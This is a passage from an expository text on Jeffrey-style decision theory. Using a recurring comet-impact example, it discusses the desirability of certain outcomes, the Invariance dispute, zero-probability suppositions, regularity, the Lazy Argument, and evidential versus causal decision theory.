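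Bradley and Stefánsson quote Jeffrey's conclusion in *The Logic of Decision* that someone who believes that a proposition is true "cannot desire that it be true", and note that he saw a precedent in Plato's *Symposium*. "Believes" has to mean complete certainty here, since even at p = 0.99 the impact scores slightly below zero. "Desire" has to mean ranking a proposition above the tautology. In that sense, someone certain of the impact can't be averse to it either.

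It is less clear that this is what people ordinarily mean by "desire". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two things we might mean by saying that it makes no sense to desire what is certain. We might mean that the agent is indifferent to it, or that the question of how strongly she desires it has no answer. The textbook suggests that common sense favours the second reading, but it adopts the first for logically necessary propositions because it is more convenient, so the zero is partly a convention. English also has words such as "glad" and "sorry" for attitudes to what we are sure of, and the proof does not rule out those attitudes.

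### Certain doom and certain safety

Because a certain outcome scores zero, Jeffrey's theory appears to treat certain doom and certain safety as equally desirable, which seems absurd. If better measurements make the agent certain that the comet will hit, then des(E) = 0, and if they make her certain that it will miss, then des(S) = 0.

The puzzle also arises when the impact is uncertain. The agent's overall prospects score zero whether the risk of impact is 90% or 10%, so it can look as though reducing the risk would achieve nothing.

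Both versions of the puzzle compare numbers from scales with different zeros. If a hiker resets her altimeter to zero at every camp, it reads zero both in the valley and on the ridge, even though the ridge is higher. Similarly, the zero of Jeffrey's scale is at 10 on the original scale when the comet agent is certain of the impact, and at 90 when she is certain of a miss. On the original scale, a certain miss is still 80 points better than a certain impact.

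She can also compare the two outcomes on a single Jeffrey scale, as long as she does so before she knows which one will happen. At p = 0.5, the impact scores −40 and survival scores 40. We use these scores to tell which announcement she hopes the astronomers will make.

Reducing the risk still has value under this convention. Suppose engineers offer her a rocket that would cut the probability of impact from 0.9 to 0.1, and that before deciding she thinks she is as likely to launch it as not. On the original scale, launching is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 82 and not launching is worth 18, so her prospects before the decision are worth 50, the average of the two. On Jeffrey's scale, launching therefore scores 32 and not launching scores −32. The difference of 64 is the full value of the lower risk, which is the 0.8 drop in the probability of impact multiplied by the 80 units at stake. Once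 she has launched the rocket and knows it, "I launched the rocket" will score zero too, but she will already have made her decision.

Comparing the agent's scores from before and after she learns something assumes that her utilities for the possible worlds stay the same. Jeffrey's rule doesn't guarantee this, because it only describes an agent at one time. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats changes of preference as a matter of judgment, not as the mechanical result of adding information to fixed desires. The comet agent might really come to care less about survival as the impact approaches. This could shrink the gap between S and E from 80 to 50, for example, whereas moving the zero leaves every gap unchanged.

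### The dispute over Invariance

Philosophers have argued about whether an outcome's desirability should change when someone learns that it is true. The argument began with a question about desire and goodness. David Lewis, in papers published in 1988 and 1996, attacked the "desire-as-belief" thesis, according to which a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If G is the proposition that A is good, and desirability runs from 0 to 1, the thesis is that

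des(A) = P(G).

Lewis also assumed what philosophers now call Invariance: learning that A is true leaves its desirability unchanged. If des_A is the agent's desirability function after she learns A, then

des_A(A) = des(A).

As Bradley and Stefánsson explain, these two assumptions together imply that learning A must not affect her confidence that A is good:

P(G) = des(A) = des_A(A) = P(G | A).

Even if P(G | A) equals P(G) for an agent at first, the two can differ after she learns something else. Suppose A is "the world survives", G is "it would be good if the world survived", and she thinks each is as likely as not and independent of the other. The four combinations of truth and falsity then each have a probability of 1/4. Learning that at least one of the propositions is true rules out one combination. If she updates her beliefs in the standard way, the other three remain equally likely,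 so P(G) rises to 2/3 while P(G | A) stays at 1/2. She can then no longer satisfy both desire-as-belief and Invariance. Lewis kept Invariance and rejected desire-as-belief.

*Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (Stefánsson 2014) rejects Invariance instead, and notes that Jeffrey and James Joyce had both accepted a thesis that implies it. Invariance conflicts with the zero result. Once the agent has learned A, she is certain of it, so des_A(A) = des_A(T) = 0. Learning A therefore changes its desirability unless that was already zero. For the comet agent at p = 0.5, the impact has a desirability of −40 before she learns of it and zero afterwards.

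Bradley and Stefánsson show that the conflict arises as long as the tautology's score stays constant, even if that score isn't zero. They think it should stay constant, because a tautology is always certain and its truth never makes any difference. The conflict also remains if A is true in only one possible world, so on their view even the desirability of a fully described world depends on whether the agent believes it is the actual one.

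Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a complete description of a possible case would include all the truths about what is good in it, so nobody would need to consult her own opinions to evaluate it. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever. He said he would have to value this case highly, because it includes the hypothesis that pain is good. He thought it had almost no chance of being true, but that was separate from its value.

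Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the argument works only if a complete description includes a claim about its own value. A description can include "it would be good if it rained tomorrow" without also including "it would be good if this whole description were true". They see no reason why defenders of desire-as-belief should accept self-referential propositions like the second. Bradley and Christian List had earlier shown how to state the thesis without such propositions, by pairing each complete set of facts with a separate set of claims about the value of those facts.

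This is a good answer to Lewis's argument, but it doesn't address a simpler reason to favor Invariance. Learning that a world is actual seems to be no reason to change how we rank it relative to other worlds.

Giving up Invariance does not save the simple form of desire-as-belief. If the tautology has a constant score c, then des_A(A) = c for every A the agent might learn, and by the thesis P(A is good | A) = c as well. She would have to be as confident that a famine is good, given a famine, as that a rich harvest is good, given a rich harvest. Bradley and Stefánsson defend more complicated versions of the thesis, which allow for many degrees of goodness and do not treat the content of claims about value as fixed.

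In their own objection to the simple version, two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and will probably drown. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving her alone, but no probability can be twice as high as one that is already close to 1. They agree that "twice as desirable" is usually meaningless, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. But desire-as-belief sets the zero at what is certainly bad and the top of the scale at what is certainly good, so someone who accepts the thesis can't answer the objection by saying that the zero is arbitrary.

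### Two ways of scaling

Outside desire-as-belief, where nothing else fixes the zero, the dispute over Invariance may be less substantial than it looks. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, shows that one can derive both Invariance and its negation from Jeffrey's averaging formula, depending on what one holds fixed. If the utilities of the possible worlds stay the same when the agent learns A, then

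des_A(A) = Σ u(w) × P(w | A) = des(A),

which is Invariance. If the tautology stays at zero, des_A(A) = 0. The two agree only when A had a score of zero all along, so in general one has to choose between keeping the utilities fixed and keeping the tautology at zero. Schwarz credits Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, with the observation that the choice is only one of scale.

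He illustrates it with two equally likely worlds, w1 with a value of +1 and w2 with a value of −1. The tautology scores zero. The agent then learns that w2 is the actual world. If the worlds' values stay fixed, w2 still scores −1. (The post has +1 here, which is a slip.) If the tautology instead stays at zero, w2 rises to zero, and w1 would have to rise to 2 to keep the same distance between them.

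The choice also affects how we score one proposition on the supposition that another is true. On the fixed scale, the desirability of A given B is

des_B(A) = des(A and B),

and on the reset scale, which puts the zero wherever B used to be, it is

des_B(A) = des(A and B) − des(B).

Bradley's *Conditional desirability* (1999) defends the formula with the subtraction. In Schwarz's version of the argument, A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to you, so having both is worth $10. If B is already true, you would surely pay $5 for A, since you would be buying only A. The reset scale gives this value, while the fixed scale values A given B at $10.

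Schwarz accepts that this is the natural answer to a question about payment, but other questions favour the fixed scale. If we ask how happy you would be to learn that A is true, supposing B is also true, the natural answer is that you would be as happy as if you had learned both. The fixed scale measures how good things are in total when A and B are both true, and the reset scale measures how much A adds. He thinks we have no ordinary notion of conditional desirability clear enough to make one scale right and the other wrong.

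Applying either formula to someone who actually learns that B is true raises a further complication. Bradley takes conditional attitudes to be parts of a person's present attitudes, which come from considering the possibility that the condition is true, rather than predictions of the attitudes she would have after learning it. So the five-dollar example may show how the agent now values A in the cases where B is true without showing how she will feel about A later.

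For the comet agent at p = 0.5, the two formulas give these scores on the supposition that the world ends:

| On the supposition of impact | Fixed scale | Reset scale |
|---|---|---|
| Good years | −30 | 10 |
| Bad years | −50 | −10 |
| The impact itself | −40 | 0 |

Good years are 20 points better than bad years in both columns. Every possibility looks bad on the fixed scale because it is compared with the even chance of survival she started with. The reset scale compares each possibility with an impact she is taking for granted.

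Schwarz generally recommends the fixed scale, because it is safer not to change scales in the middle of a calculation. The fixed scale also preserves some information that the reset scale loses. If the comet agent goes from p = 0.5 to certainty that the comet will hit, the tautology's value drops from 0 to −40 on the fixed scale, which shows how much worse her prospects have become. On the reset scale, it stays at zero. The reset scale is more convenient for working out what a further improvement would be worth to her from then on.

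Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, but their position is close to this view. They say that Invariance fails because of how Jeffrey turns a ranking into numbers, and that the ranking of worlds by goodness need not change when beliefs do. They still think it right to keep the tautology's desirability constant, because desirability is supposed to measure the difference a proposition makes, whereas Schwarz sees only a choice of scale. The disagreement would be larger for someone who believed that the numbers were basic and did not merely represent a ranking. Bradley and Stefánsson find that belief implausible, because the numbers we use for length and temperature represent comparisons such as "longer than" and "warmer than", and they expect desirability to work the same way.

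Learning can, however, change a causal score for reasons unrelated to scaling. Schwarz calls the score that causal decision theory assigns to an act its "choiceworthiness". In the earlier Newcomb problem, with its 90% accurate predictor, taking only the closed box has a causal score of 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 before the agent decides. If she becomes certain that she will do this, she also becomes 90% confident that the million is in the box, and the score rises to $900,000. The zero stays fixed, and the score rises because she has learned something about the contents of the box. The comet agent learns nothing comparable about the end of the world when she becomes certain of it. On the original scale, it is worth 10 both before and after she becomes certain, against 90 for survival.

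## How to rank a certain outcome against an alternative with no chance

When the comet agent becomes certain of the impact, Jeffrey's formula no longer gives her a score for survival. The formula weights each world w by its probability given survival, and the usual definition of that probability is

P(w | S) = P(w and S) / P(S).

When P(S) = 0, this is 0/0, so Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006) defines conditional probability and conditional desirability only for conditions with nonzero probability.

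A score of zero for the impact would not stop her from preferring survival, because survival would only need a higher score. The missing score is the real obstacle, and Jeffrey's averaging rule cannot supply it. Once the impact is certain, the rule becomes

des(E) × 1 + des(S) × 0 = 0,

which is true whether des(S) is 80, 0 or −1,000. So the theory does not make her indifferent between survival and extinction. It just puts no constraint on how she ranks them.

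### Taking the limit

As the impact became more likely, her score for survival approached 80 and her score for the impact approached 0. One way to fill the gap is to use these limits as her scores once she is certain.

This assumes that the probabilities given survival settle down as survival becomes less likely. They did in the original example, where good and bad years stayed equally likely throughout. But suppose the world could survive in two ways. The comet might miss cleanly, which she values at 90, or it might break up and leave a ruined planet, which she values at 30. If the two stay equally likely as both probabilities shrink, survival is always worth 60. If instead a clean miss has a probability of ε and a break-up has the much smaller probability ε², survival is worth

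(90ε + 30ε²) / (ε + ε²) = (90 + 30ε) / (1 + ε),

which approaches 90 as ε approaches zero. If we swap the two probabilities, the limit is 30. In all three cases she ends up certain of the impact, so her certainty alone cannot tell us which limit to use. Her past doubts might, but someone who has always been certain has no past doubts to consult.

### Conditional probability without division

Another repair is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assign a number P(A | B) directly to each pair of propositions. For any B that the agent can consistently suppose, the numbers P(A | B) obey the ordinary laws of probability. They must also satisfy the product rule

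P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

The unconditional probability of A is P(A | T), its probability given a tautology T. When P(B | C) is above zero, P(A | B and C) equals the usual ratio, P(A and B | C) / P(B | C). When P(B | C) is zero, P(A | B and C) can still have a value. For example, an infinitely thin dart has zero probability of hitting any particular point on a board, but if we suppose it hit one of two points, it still seems reasonable to think each equally likely.

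Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, favours treating conditional probabilities as basic in this way, partly because the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1 even if the agent has no unconditional probability for it. If the comet agent thinks good and bad years are equally likely given survival, a Popper function gives survival its old value of 90. That is 80 more than the value of the impact, so she prefers survival.

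However, her unconditional probabilities don't determine these new numbers. If B is survival and C is the tautology, the product rule reduces to 0 = P(A | S) × 0, which is true whatever the value of P(A | S). We can't discover the numbers from her bets either. The usual test is a conditional bet, which *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting* (Williams 2010) describes as a bet that returns the stake if the condition is false. The comet agent is certain that she would get her stake back from any bet conditional on survival, so she has no reason to refuse one at any price. Her opinions about what survival would be like must therefore be attitudes that her bets don't reveal, much like her preference for survival.

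It also matters whether the comet agent is absolutely certain or only "almost" certain, a distinction Levi (2007) draws in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but sequences in which it doesn't remain serious possibilities. If the agent thinks of survival like one of those sequences, she can suppose it without giving up any belief. But if she has ruled it out entirely, she must give up some belief to suppose it, and it is not obvious which one.

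### Two ways to suppose that the comet misses

Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds of supposition. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Shear, 2019) explains that when we suppose something indicatively, we ask what we would expect if we learned it was true, and when we suppose it subjunctively, we ask how things would be if a "local miracle" suddenly made it true. According to *The logic of partial supposition* (Eva and Hartmann, 2021), the most popular formal treatments are conditionalization for the indicative kind and David Lewis's method of imaging for the subjunctive kind.

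Conditionalization removes the worlds in which the supposition is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Imaging moves probability instead. Each world passes its probability to the most similar world in which the supposition is true. Suppose the comet agent is certain of the impact and thinks good and bad years equally likely. Imaging on survival moves half of the probability to survival with good years and half to survival with bad years, so survival is worth

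0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90.

This involves no division, so it works even though survival had zero probability. Schwarz notes that James Joyce's version of causal decision theory uses subjunctive probabilities to measure how choiceworthy an act is and ordinary conditional probabilities to measure desirability, with the same utilities for worlds in both. Joyce nevertheless argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000) that causal decision theory itself needs Jeffrey's theory as its basic account of rational desire.

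The two kinds of supposition can lead to different conclusions. If the comet in fact misses, the astronomers must have made a mistake. But if it were to miss because something knocked it off course next week, their work up to then could still have been correct.

To see how this could affect her ranking, suppose the astronomers' model also predicts that a cloud of fragments behind the comet will pass harmlessly. If the fragments hit the Earth, people would survive, but in such misery that the agent values this outcome at −40. She values the comet's impact at 10 and a miss by both the comet and the fragments at 90. Given that the comet in fact misses, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is also wrong about the fragments. But she thinks that if something were to deflect the comet, the fragments would still pass harmlessly.

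| Supposition | Chance that fragments hit | Value of survival | Value of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comet in fact misses | 0.8 | 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 90 = −14 | 10 |
| The comet were to miss | 0 | 90 | 10 |

Learning that the comet will miss would be bad news for her, because it would probably mean that something worse was coming. But she can still wish that it were going to miss. This wish seems closer to what people mean by a preference against the inevitable, since someone who wishes that a comet would miss is not usually hoping that the astronomers are wrong.

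Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) draw a related distinction in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. They argue that conditionalization is a probabilistic version of belief revision, which corrects our opinions about an unchanged world, while imaging is a probabilistic version of belief update, which adjusts our opinions as the world changes. Imaging seems to fit the comet agent better, because the agent wants the world itself to be different.

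Imaging has its own difficulty, because we have to decide which worlds are most similar. The comet might miss because something deflects it next week or because it never formed. If it had never formed, nobody would have spent years dreading it, and she might care about that. Basing judgments of similarity on causes can make them less arbitrary. When she supposes that the comet in fact misses, she reasons back to probable causes, such as a bad model, but when she supposes that it were to miss, she leaves the earlier causes alone and considers only the effects. Gebharter (2026) proposes a causal account that covers both kinds of supposition, but we still have to choose where the change begins.

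### Ranking complete worlds

The agent can also rank worlds directly. Schwarz explains that if a proposition can be true in only one way, its desirability does not depend on probabilities. The agent can therefore rank survival with good years (utility 100) above the end of the world with good years (utility 20), even if she gives survival no chance. This assumes she has utilities for worlds she is sure are not actual. The method also ranks only complete worlds, whereas survival can come about in many ways.

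Sometimes the ranking of worlds is enough to compare the two outcomes. Bradley's Averaging Slogan is the principle that a prospect is never better than the best way it could come true or worse than the worst. In the original comet example, survival must therefore be worth between 80 and 100, and the end of the world between 0 and 20. Survival is at least 60 points better whatever weights we use, so the division by zero does not affect the ranking. But with the fragments, survival could be worth anywhere from −40 to 100. Whether it is better than the impact then depends on the weights, so she has to decide which kind of supposition she means.

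### Null events in Savage's theory

Savage's theory distinguishes preferences between acts from preferences between their consequences. In his theory, an event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in their consequences if that event occurs. Once the comet agent is certain of the impact, a miss is a null event.

Suppose she can sign one of two contracts. Both give her good years if the comet hits. If it misses, the full contract gives her good years and the limited contract gives her bad ones. Their expected utilities are

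full contract: 1 × 20 + 0 × 100 = 20

limited contract: 1 × 20 + 0 × 80 = 20.

She ranks the contracts equally, but she still prefers good years to bad years. Savage ranks consequences by comparing constant acts, and she values an act that brings good years whatever happens at 20 and one that brings bad years whatever happens at 0. As Bradley points out, Savage's approach makes preferences between consequences independent of the state in which they occur. So her preference also holds for the case in which the comet misses, even though she gives that case zero probability.

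This works for good and bad years because she could have either kind of year whether the comet hits or misses. She could not survive in both cases, so the method does not rank survival.

Bradley's own theory allows preferences to depend on the state. One of his axioms is that the agent prefers "A if F" to "B if F" exactly when she prefers "F and A" to "F and B". If F had zero probability, every prospect of the form "A if F" would have the same value, so by the axiom she would have to be indifferent between all the ways F could be true. One of his central theorems assumes strictly positive probabilities, which avoids the problem.

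The tie between the contracts may seem wrong, since the full contract is never worse and would be better if the comet missed. Vallentyne's *Standard decision theory corrected* raises a similar problem for cases with infinitely many equally probable states. A gamble that pays a million dollars in a thousand of these states, and nothing in the rest, has an expected value of zero, the same as getting nothing in every state.

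We could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of an act that is never worse and sometimes better. The comet agent would then take the full contract if it cost nothing extra, but would not pay a penny more for it. The rule makes sense if she still considers a miss a serious possibility. If she has ruled out a miss, it is hard to see why she should care what the contract provides if the comet misses.

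### Whether anyone should be certain

Perhaps the problem would never arise for a rational agent. Many philosophers accept some version of *regularity*, the principle that anything possible should have a positive probability. Hájek lists Rudolf Carnap, David Lewis and Jeffrey among those who have proposed versions of it.

One argument for regularity concerns learning. As Pruss (2021) explains, we should be able to confirm a hypothesis such as relativity theory, but we cannot do so if we start by giving it a credence of zero. Under Bayes's theorem, the probability of survival given some data D is

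P(S | D) = P(D | S) × P(S) / P(D),

which is zero whenever P(S) is zero and P(D) is not. No photograph of the comet drifting off course could raise her probability for survival. A regular agent might instead give the impact a probability of 0.999999. On Jeffrey's scale, survival would then score 79.99992 and the impact −0.00008.

This is a good reply for comets, since astronomers could always be mistaken, but it is less convincing as a general principle. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, yet standard probability theory gives this a probability of zero, because the probability can be no greater than 1/2ⁿ for any number of tosses n. Some defenders of regularity give such events infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

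Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian Regularity*, endorses an objection by Timothy Williamson. Let x be the probability that every toss in an infinite sequence lands heads. This requires the first toss to land heads, which has probability one half, and all the later tosses to land heads too. The later tosses form an infinite sequence just like the original, so they should also all land heads with probability x. Hence x = x/2, and x must be zero.

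*Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that, if there are enough propositions, no assignment of probabilities can be regular, even with infinitesimals. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that we do not need infinitesimals, because the full mathematical structure of a probability function, and not just its numbers, already captures the distinctions that matter. For instance, a possible event with zero probability occurs in some of the worlds the agent considers, while an impossible one occurs in none.

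The principle also depends on what "possible" means. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) leaves open whether the principle covers all logically possible worlds or some narrower set. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek gives special attention to a reading on which something is possible if the agent's beliefs don't rule it out. On this reading, someone who has ruled out survival can give it zero probability without violating regularity.

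Ordinary learning also produces certainty, because an agent who updates by conditionalization gives probability 1 to whatever she learns. Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that changes an agent's probabilities without making her certain. An agent who always used it could stay regular.

Even then, the two kinds of supposition would give her different values. In the fragments example, an agent who gives the impact a probability of 0.999999 can calculate the value of survival without dividing by zero. But learning that the comet will miss could still be bad news, worth −14 to her, even though she values survival at about 90 when she considers what would happen if it missed.

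### Certainty about one's own acts

An agent may also be certain of what she will do. In the earlier comet example, launching the rocket cuts the probability of impact from 0.9 to 0.1, so launching is worth 82 and not launching is worth 18. If the agent is certain that she will launch, "I do not launch" has zero probability. Jeffrey's formula then gives no score for not launching, although she could still decide not to launch.

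Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to an agent assigning probabilities to her own options while she deliberates. Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) argues that these probabilities play no role in decisions, since the agent only needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the results. He criticized Jeffrey's model for assigning probabilities to acts.

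Levi supports the same conclusion with an argument about betting. Suppose someone offers the comet agent a bet in which she gives up 4 units of utility and receives 5 if she launches. She already prefers launching, so she can take the bet, launch, and end up with 83 instead of 82. She should be willing to give up any amount below 5 for this bet, which makes her betting rate for launching 1. If betting rates measure beliefs, she is already certain that she will launch. On Levi's view, not launching is then no longer an option for her, and she has nothing left to decide. He claims only that probabilities for one's own acts are useless in deliberation, not that they are always incoherent.

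Hájek replies that betting rates do not always measure beliefs, because a bet can change the probability of the thing it is about. He is confident he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he might lie awake worrying about it. A bet on one's own choice also changes the probability of that choice. He adds that someone can be certain she will not do something and still be able to do it.

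He also quotes Edward Elliott's reply to the argument from uselessness, and the reply applies directly to the comet. On the orthodox view, utilities for events outside our control play no role in choice, just as probabilities for our own acts play none. But Elliott says he can judge which of two events he would rather be true even if he knows the matter is "entirely beyond my control". If being useless in choice showed that we have no probabilities for our acts, it would also show that the comet agent has no preference about the impact.

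Joyce thinks that being an agent includes the freedom to form beliefs about one's own acts. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that these beliefs are so closely tied to the immediate causes of the acts that a deliberating agent can create her own evidence and believe what she wants about what she will do. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price think that his dispute with Levi is largely about words, because Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Levi's side would call intentions. They also note that Joyce lets a deliberating agent ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

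The comet agent can therefore set aside her certainty that she will launch and ask what would happen if she did not. Under this subjunctive supposition, not launching has a value of 18, even though she gives it zero probability, and she can compare that with the value of 82 for launching.

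## From preferring that something not happen to preferring the means of preventing it

Launching the rocket had no downside for the comet agent, so she only had to compare the chances of survival with and without it. Most means of prevention do have downsides. How great a downside should she accept, and what can we conclude about her preference if no available means is worth its downsides?

### What a means is worth

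Suppose the only way to deflect the comet is a research programme that would take over the agent's life. If she joins, she will spend her remaining years badly instead of well, which costs her 20 units whether or not the comet hits. Let q be the probability of survival if she stays out and q + d the probability if she joins. Then

EU(join) = (q + d) × 80 + (1 − q − d) × 0 = 80q + 80d

EU(stay out) = q × 100 + (1 − q) × 20 = 80q + 20.

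Joining is better when 80d is greater than 20, so the programme must raise the chance of survival by more than 0.25. The starting probability q cancels out, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 is worth as much to her as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9. In general, the value of a means is the change it makes in the probability of an outcome, multiplied by the difference in utility between that outcome and its absence.

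| Rise in the chance of survival | Value of the rise | Value minus the lost good years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | −19.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −20 |

A rise of 0.01 in her chance of survival is worth some of her good years, but not all of them. If she has ten years left and each good one adds 2 units, she should give up nearly five months of good living for that rise. She should give up nothing for a rise of zero. Her preference for survival is equally strong in every row, because the gap is always 80.

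In the last row, the agent's refusal to act against the comet does not show that she is indifferent to the impact. A means can be worthless to her either because she does not care about the outcome or because the means does not affect it, and we cannot tell which from her refusal alone. She would stay out of the programme if it raised the chance of survival by 0.2 and join if it raised it by 0.3, but this difference would not mean that she had started to care about the world.

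People also make the opposite mistake of reasoning that because the end of the world would be so terrible, something must be worth doing about it. A stronger preference does reduce how much a means must help to justify a sacrifice. If survival were 8,000 units better than extinction, she should give up her good years for a rise of 0.0025 or more in the probability of survival. So any means that helps at all would be worth the sacrifice if survival were sufficiently better than extinction. But a means that doesn't help isn't worth the sacrifice however bad extinction would be, and how bad the impact would be is no evidence that a rocket would work. If the rocket were likely to knock a harmless comet into the Earth, the same strong preference would be a reason not to launch it.

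The comet agent might also care about trying. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a mother who has one treat and two children, and who would rather toss a coin than pick a child, because that is fairer. Her preference looks odd only if we leave fairness out of the description of the outcomes. Similarly, if the comet agent gives 5 units to having done her best, she loses 15 units by joining the programme instead of 20, so she should join if it raises the chance of survival by more than 15/80, or 0.1875. If she gives more than 20 units to having done her best, she should join even a hopeless programme. She would then join because she wants to have tried, and her preference for survival would give her no further reason.

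The 0.25 threshold follows from how we measured the agent's utilities. On that scale, survival with bad years is as good to her as an 80% chance of the best outcome, so a 25% chance of such survival is as good as a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of the best outcome, which is also what her good years before the end are worth. If she accepts the standard axioms, she is committed to this threshold. This is a better defence than an argument described in the same textbook, that maximizing expected utility will probably produce the highest average utility over many independent decisions, as long as the probabilities and utilities are not too extreme. That argument is little help here, because nobody will face this decision twice and the comet could end the series.

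### The Lazy Argument

All this assumes that some acts do change what will happen. According to an ancient argument, none do. Cicero's *de Fato*, written in 44 BC, reports that philosophers called it the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing all his life. Origen, in *Contra Celsum*, gives a full version:

1. If fate has decreed that you will recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
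2. If fate has decreed that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has decreed one or the other.
4. So it is pointless to call a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument works just as well if we replace "fate has decreed" with "it has been true from all eternity", so rejecting fate does not answer it. Anyone who thinks statements about next week are already true or false therefore has to find some other mistake in the argument.

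The argument that acting is pointless when the outcome is fated must have a flaw, because the same reasoning gives ridiculous results elsewhere. Origen compares it to telling a man who wants children that he need not sleep with a woman, since fate has decreed whether he will have children, whatever he does.

Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed in fate, tried to identify the mistake. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple fated events from compound ones. His example of a simple event was Socrates dying on a certain day, whatever he did. But it could not be fated that Laius would father Oedipus whether or not he slept with his wife, or that Milo would compete at Olympia whether or not he had an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", meaning fated together. A patient's recovery and the doctor's visit may also be fated together, in which case the visit is part of how he recovers.

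"You will recover whether or not you call a doctor" has two meanings. It can mean only that you are going to recover, whichever of the two you are in fact going to do. That follows from the decree, but it leaves open whether the doctor will be the one who cures you. It can also mean that you would recover even if you did not call. Calling is pointless only if this stronger claim is true, and it does not follow from the decree. Read this way, premise 1 is false if you are going to be cured by a drug that only the doctor can supply, and premise 2 is false if you are going to die because you never send for the drug.

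The comet agent could make the same mistake with a decision table.

| | The comet will hit | The comet will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Join the programme | 0 | 80 |
| Stay out | 20 | 100 |

Staying out is 20 units better in both columns, but joining can still be the better choice. Suppose the programme would raise the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.9. Joining is then worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, and staying out is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Comparing the options column by column is safe only if her choice does not affect which column she is in. This is why *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts.

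Sometimes the outcome really is independent of her choice. If nothing anyone could build would reach the comet in time, it will hit whether or not she joins, in the strong sense required for the argument to work. The comet's impact is a better example of a simple fated event than the death of Socrates, because he could presumably have died a day earlier by jumping off a cliff.

An accurate prediction does not establish this kind of independence. Origen argues that foreseeing an event does not cause it, and that the event would have happened even if nobody had predicted it. But a prediction may be correct because of what people are going to do. An astronomer who knows that no government will pay for a rocket can predict the impact with complete confidence, though a rocket would have prevented it. Likewise, if past causes fix an outcome only by fixing what the agent does, the outcome still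 depends on her act, and it is not settled in the sense that makes it unavoidable.

Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, objected to fate on other grounds. According to Cicero, he argued that if earlier causes produced everything, nothing would be in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded that fate does not govern everything. His objection concerns whether a patient who is fated to call the doctor does so freely. Even if the patient does not, the Lazy Argument still fails, because medicine can cure someone who was fated to take it.

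### Signs and causes

It can be unclear whether an act "makes a difference" when it is a sign of an outcome but does nothing to cause it. Suppose that centuries ago an astronomer calculated the comet's path. He usually passed on a fondness for a certain rite to his descendants if he found that the comet would miss, but usually did not if he found that it would hit. (We can imagine many valleys, each with its own comet and astronomer.) His calculations are lost, and the comet agent is one of his descendants. The rite would use up her good years, a loss of 20, and it does not move the comet. But performing it would be a good sign, since the probability of survival is 0.7 given that she performs it and 0.3 given that she doesn't.

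Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by the probability of the state s given the act a:

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

This makes the rite worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56, and skipping it worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, so the theory recommends the rite. The higher chance of survival adds 0.4 × 80 = 32, which is more than the 20 lost by performing the rite.

Causal decision theory uses a different probability:

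U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses it to compare the theories. "Do(a)" means that the agent imagines setting her act to a while holding fixed everything her act does not influence, including the comet's path. If she starts with a 0.5 probability of survival, it stays 0.5 whether or not she performs the rite, so performing it is worth 40 and skipping it is worth 60. The theory recommends against the rite because it makes her no safer and leaves her 20 worse off.

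In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Gibbard and Harper take the causal approach, on which someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. If the comet agent performed the rite, the comet would stay on its course. A friend who had found the lost calculations would tell her to skip the rite whether the comet was going to hit or miss, so she can know what the friend would advise without knowing the result of the calculations.

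David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him but think he chose the wrong example. He used Newcomb's problem, where some rival theories also recommend taking only the closed box.

Levinstein and Soares give a better example, which they call XOR Blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from an honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He writes that he sent it because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. Given the letter, paying is a sure sign that she has no termites, and refusing is a sure sign that she does. Under evidential decision theory,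 her expected loss is therefore $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she should pay. But the termites are either there already or not, and paying leaves her $1,000 poorer in both cases. Her willingness to pay affects only the circumstances in which she gets such letters.

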